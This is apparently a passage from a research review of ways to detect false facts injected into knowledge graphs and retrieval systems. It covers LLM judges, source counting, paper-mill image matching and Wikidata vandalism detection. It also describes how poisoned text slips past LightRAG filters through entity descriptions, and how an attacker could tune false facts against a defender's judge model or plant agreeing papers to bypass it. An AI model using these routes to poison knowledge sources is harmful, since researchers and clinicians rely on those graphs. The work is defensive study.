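*GuardRAG* (2026) avoids such refusals by removing suspicious material before the model answers, although it works with ordinary text retrieval, not graphs. It groups the retrieved documents by meaning and discards groups that look coordinated. Its stated weaknesses are that it may miss an attack when only a few poisoned documents are retrieved, and may discard true documents because they agree closely.

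The building-rules study also found that text could get past all three layers through the written descriptions LightRAG stores of each entity and relation, which do not record which document they came from. The poisoned text had reached the language model this way. When the researcher left a genuine amendment off the list of approved documents, the filter withheld its passages, but its wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases.

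## Evidence from outside the graph: language-model judges, corroboration and sources

Some false facts can be detected only with evidence from outside the graph. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) distinguishes tests of coherence, which check a fact against the graph's own patterns, from tests of correspondence, which check it against outside sources. Coherence tests are fast but miss errors that fit the graph. Correspondence tests can catch such errors, but they are slow and only as reliable as the outside source.

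### Asking a language model

The simplest outside check turns a triple into a sentence and asks a language model to judge it, since the model has learned from far more text than went into most graphs. In *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this check to clean a graph of everyday events before building questions from it. One triple in the graph, for example, is that a person who repels an attack is seen as brave. They scored each sentence from 0 to 1 with Vera, an existing language model trained to rate commonsense statements, and removed triples that scored below 0.5.

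Fang and colleagues then checked 40 triples by hand in each of three score bands and found 4 plausible ones at scores of 0 to 0.1, 13 at 0.2 to 0.25, and 20 at around 0.5. Vera's scores were informative, but half the triples near the cut-off were plausible, so the filter must have removed many acceptable ones. It removed about 14% of the graph according to the paper's appendix, but about 10% according to the main text. The hand check did not cover scores well above 0.5, so it does not show how many implausible triples remained.

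Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, tested four newer models on facts that people had labelled true or false. They gave each model six worked examples but no documents to consult. The false facts from NELL and DBpedia (a graph extracted from Wikipedia) are real errors, while those in FactBench are planted.

| Model | NELL: detection rate | false alarm rate | DBpedia: detection rate | false alarm rate | FactBench: detection rate | false alarm rate |
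|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R (32 billion parameters) | 57% | 12% | 71% | 38% | 82% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion) | 65% | 18% | 82% | 48% | 94% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 43% | 9% | 43% | 25% | 77% | 30% |
| Mistral NeMo (12 billion) | 78% | 28% | 72% | 48% | 93% | 54% |

Every model caught more of the planted errors than of the real ones. None would be usable as an automatic filter. At the rates measured on DBpedia, for example, DeepSeek-V3 would delete 48% of true facts. Marchesin and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, which was about as good as the best open models on the real errors and only slightly better on FactBench.

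These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably recognise more true facts. But general knowledge cannot establish whether a laboratory result published last week is genuine, so a model can judge such a new claim only by its plausibility.

Chapman and Lassmann (2026), in *Interaction-finder*, asked GPT-5 to rate the plausibility of biological associations from 1 to 9 without showing it any evidence. The ratings separated known associations from false ones with an AUC of 0.89. However, they made the false pairs by combining entities from distant contexts, whereas an attacker would choose a pair from the same context. GPT-4 missed most of the false abstracts in the Scorpius study.

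Language models can judge facts cheaply. In the test by Marchesin and colleagues, four models judged all 9,344 DBpedia facts for about $7, whereas three expert opinions on a single fact would cost about $17. The low price also helps attackers. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 or pay to use GPT-5, so an attacker who knows which model a defender uses doesn't need a surrogate. For a few dollars, the attacker could test thousands of candidate facts on the same model and discard those it rejects.

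### Giving the judge documents

A model that can read relevant documents does not have to rely on memory. Shami and colleagues tested this on 13,530 facts from FactBench, DBpedia and YAGO. Their program rewrites each triple as a sentence, generates questions about it, and searches Google for the sentence and the three most relevant questions. It then selects ten documents and gives passages from them to the judge.

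The table shows each model's F1 on false facts, with and without documents. F1 combines precision and detection rate. The last row gives the F1 of a rule that flags every fact as false, calculated from the share of false facts in each set.

| Model | FactBench (46% false): without | with | DBpedia (15% false): without | with | YAGO (1% false): without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
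| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mistral | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Flag everything | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Documents helped the models a great deal with FactBench's planted errors but only a little with the real errors in DBpedia. On YAGO, where only about 14 of the 1,386 facts are false, the models did about as well as a method that flags every fact. A few injected facts in a large graph would be much rarer still.

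Giving the judge documents sometimes made it worse at recognising true facts. For example, Gemma 2's F1 on true DBpedia facts fell from 0.85 to 0.79. The models also made fewer mistakes on common knowledge than on obscure facts, so this check shares some of the weaknesses of an embedding model.

Shami and colleagues also had four models vote, but the vote did not consistently beat the best single model. When the models worked from memory, the vote tied on 16% to 19% of facts. With documents, ties fell to between 6% and 9%, partly because all four models read the same evidence. One misleading web page could therefore sway all of them, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

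Fetching the web pages took nearly six minutes per fact, while a judge needed about two or three seconds to read the passages and decide. At that rate, checking a million facts one after another would take more than eleven years. A defender could run many searches at once, but would still have to pay for the computing.

A search for evidence can also return the attacker's document. Suppose a false abstract links a drug to a protein that no other paper connects with it. A search for that link will probably find the false abstract first, and a judge that accepts it as evidence will confirm the injected fact. Shami and colleagues avoided circular checking by excluding pages from the graph's original sources, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia. A defender would also have to exclude any copies and summaries of the suspect document, including those on other sites. That may leave no evidence for a true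 new discovery.

Chapman and Lassmann's program helps people check sources themselves. It searches the literature for associations, attaches quotations to each one, and checks every quotation against its source article. About 98% of some 200,000 quotations matched, and the program discarded the rest. The researchers read 60 of the cited passages and found that 54 supported the stated association. Checking the quotations protects users from evidence invented by a language model, and having them lets a reviewer go straight to the relevant sentence. But an accurate quotation from a fraudulent paper also passes the check.

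### Counting sources

Another way to use outside evidence is to require more than one source for each fact. Ofer, Linial and Shahaf (2026) applied this rule in *InterFeat* to SemMedDB, a database of statements extracted from medical literature. Their program looks for unexpected risk factors for disease and uses SemMedDB to rule out known ones. To reduce extraction errors, they kept only statements supported by at least two separate papers, which left 12.9 million of the database's 130 million statements.

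The rule may have removed less than 90% of the facts, because the two numbers may count different things. A database like this can record the same triple every time a paper states it. If the 130 million includes such repeats and the 12.9 million counts distinct triples, the surviving triples account for at least 25.8 million of the original records, because each has at least two. The other records could contain at most 104.2 million distinct triples, so at least 11% of distinct triples survived. The share could be much higher if often-repeated triples account for many of the records. In Lan and colleagues' hospital graph, where the counts do refer to distinct links, fewer than 4% survived a similar rule.

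Any rule that requires two sources rejects new discoveries, because every finding has only one source when it first appears. Ofer and colleagues mention that other scientists ridiculed the idea that *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers until one of its proponents experimented on himself. A graph with this rule would have left out the first report of the true cause.

A test of InterFeat gives some idea of how often the literature lags behind the evidence. The researchers gave the program only information available up to 2011. Depending on the disease, up to 21% of the risk factors it found in patient records first appeared in the literature after that date. A graph's owner could mark single-source facts as provisional instead of deleting them, and keep them out of answers that doctors rely on until a second group reports the same result.

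Two documents may not be independent sources. Suppose each of two papers has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a certain link. If their errors are independent, the chance that both report it is 0.25%. If the second paper repeats the first, the chance is still 5%. If an attacker writes both, a rule requiring two papers only forces the attacker to write a second one.

*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) uses both ideas to build test questions for AI agents that do scientific work. It accepts a claim only if at least two distinct documents contain it. It also grades the evidence as weak, medium or strong, based partly on the number of independent sources and how much the text hedges. These are reasonable signs of quality in papers written in good faith, but an attacker can write without hedging and publish under several names.

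A stricter rule could require different authors, laboratories and experimental data, but paper mills can meet the first two requirements. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, 2024) explains that papers from the same mill can share fabricated content even though their authors and institutions have no connection. A program that counted author groups would treat these papers as independent confirmation.

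### Tracing papers to their source

Some graph builders exclude papers they have reason to distrust. *Diseases 2.0* (Grissa, Junge and colleagues, 2022) describes a database of links between diseases and genes, most of them extracted automatically from the literature. The database updates its collection of papers every week and drops any that PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, has marked as retracted. Grissa and colleagues also removed 826 papers that investigators had attributed to paper mills.

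This kind of exclusion removes almost no true facts, because the 826 papers amount to about one for every 27,000 English abstracts in PubMed. Removing a paper also removes its contribution to every link, so a false link with no other support disappears at the next update. But the method works only after someone has identified the paper, and retraction can be slow. According to Cardenuto and colleagues, investigators had listed more than 1,300 suspected paper-mill products by March 2021, and journals had retracted only 370 of them.

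The database also limits the confidence rating of links found only by text mining. A link from an expert-curated source gets five stars. A text-mined link gets one star for every two standard deviations by which the disease and the gene occur together more often than chance would predict, up to a maximum of four. An attacker could therefore raise a false link's rating by publishing more papers, but not to the level of a curated fact.

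Cardenuto and colleagues try to find paper-mill products before they appear on any list. Their program extracts the figures from a collection of papers and separates them into panels, such as microscope photographs and charts. A neural network then produces a description of each panel that changes little when someone crops, resizes or recolours it. The program searches for matching panels and builds a network linking the papers that share them.

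They tested it on 4,869 documents, including 121 suspected paper-mill products, and report that it linked papers that had reused one another's images. The researchers stress that shared content does not prove misconduct, so a link is only a reason to investigate. But a defender can use links to identify apparently independent papers that may have the same origin and should count as one source.

Image matching would not have caught the Scorpius attack, which added a single abstract with no figures. An attacker who publishes several full papers can also avoid a match by making new images for each one. Image matching is therefore most useful against paper mills that save money by reusing material. These mills may also be the source of many false links between genes and cancers.

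### Who edited Wikidata

An open graph like Wikidata records every edit and the account that made it. The vandalism detector by Trokhymovych and colleagues uses this record and the content of the edit. It turns each change into text, and a multilingual language model estimates how likely other editors are to undo the change. A second model combines this estimate with information about the edit and its author. A version that used only content did about as well as one that used only the edit and author information, and the combination did better than either.

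Patrollers would find 70% of the vandalism by reviewing the most suspicious 4% of edits, and 90% by reviewing 9%. If they reviewed enough to catch 99%, about four in five of the edits they reviewed would be harmless. The proportion of harmless edits would be higher on Wikidata itself, because the researchers kept all the undone edits that met their criteria but only a sample of the others.

These figures are weak evidence of how well carefully chosen false facts can be detected. An edit counted as vandalism if someone had undone it, excluding disputes between editors and cases where people undid their own work. A false fact convincing enough to escape notice therefore counted as a good edit, both in training and in the main test.

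In another test, an experienced editor judged 1,000 edits. The detector reached an AUC of 0.932 on the 755 edits the editor was sure about. The score excludes the other 245, although a well-concealed false fact would most likely fall in that group.

Using information about editors also disadvantages honest newcomers. The detector was 4.4 times as likely to flag an edit from an anonymous user as one from a registered user, compared with 5.7 times for ORES, the system Wikidata was using. Some of the gap reflects a real difference in vandalism, but wrongly rejecting newcomers' edits can drive them away. A patient attacker could avoid suspicion by registering an account and making useful edits for a few months first. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the published code and data to design edits that the detector misses.

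ORES, which dates from 2016, was still in use when the study appeared in May 2025. The new detector needed further testing and discussion with Wikidata's editors before it could replace ORES. It also had to keep up with every edit without graphics processors, which ruled out most large language models.

### Deciding what to check first

Combining a plausibility score with an outside check means choosing between catching more injected facts and rejecting fewer true ones. Suppose a ranking filter catches 20% of injected facts with a false alarm rate of 5%, and a language-model judge catches 70% with a false alarm rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, rejecting a fact that fails either check catches 76% of injected facts but also rejects 24% of true ones. Rejecting only facts that fail both lowers the false alarm rate to 1% but also lowers the detection rate to 14%.

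In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. Both checks favour typical statements, so a fact chosen to pass one will often pass the other. Information about the source is a better complement, because a typical fact can still come from an untrustworthy paper or account.

Using the plausibility score to decide which facts to check first avoids deleting true facts on weak evidence. At six minutes per fact, finding documents for 1,000 new facts a day would take 100 hours of computer time. Finding them for only the 100 least plausible facts would take ten hours.

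Marchesin and colleagues also used model verdicts to guide experts, but they wanted to estimate how much of a graph is true. They averaged the votes of four models for the facts about each entity, grouped entities with similar averages, and had experts judge a sample from every group. For NELL, this cut the number of facts the experts had to judge from 116 to 54. The models' mistakes could make the sampling less efficient, but they did not bias the estimate, which came only from the human verdicts.

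To do this for graphs of 20 million facts, the researchers had the four models judge 50,000 facts from each graph, at a cost of $34 per graph, and trained small models to imitate them. Having the original four judge every fact in one graph would have cost about $14,000. The result gives the owner the base rate needed for calibration, to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to describe accidental errors, but 100 injected facts among a million would not change it noticeably.

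If the least plausible facts are checked first, an injected fact that scores well will be among the last to be checked. Letting consistent facts skip the check creates a similar problem. Chapman and Lassmann's program accepts associations directly when the evidence in different documents agrees, and sends the rest to a language-model judge. This saves money when errors are accidental, but an attacker who planted several papers that agreed with one another could bypass the judge.

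The owner can reduce this weakness by also checking some high-scoring facts at random. A 5% sample with a reliable check has a 5% chance of catching a single injected fact, but a 64% chance of catching at least one of twenty. If the graph records where each fact came from, finding one can lead the owner to others from the same paper or account. An attacker can make this harder by spreading the facts across many sources, though this takes more work.

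Random checks would rarely catch an attack like Scorpius, which needs only one false fact. But that fact only helps the attacker if it changes the graph's answers. The owner could therefore compare important rankings before and after admitting new facts, and ask an expert to examine any single-source fact that moves a drug into the top ten for a disease. Estimating these changes with a method like CRIAGE could take less computation than retraining the model for every new fact. Genuine discoveries would also change the rankings, so the expert would see many true facts, but the checks would still be useful because researchers may be about to spend money on a drug that has just entered the top ten.
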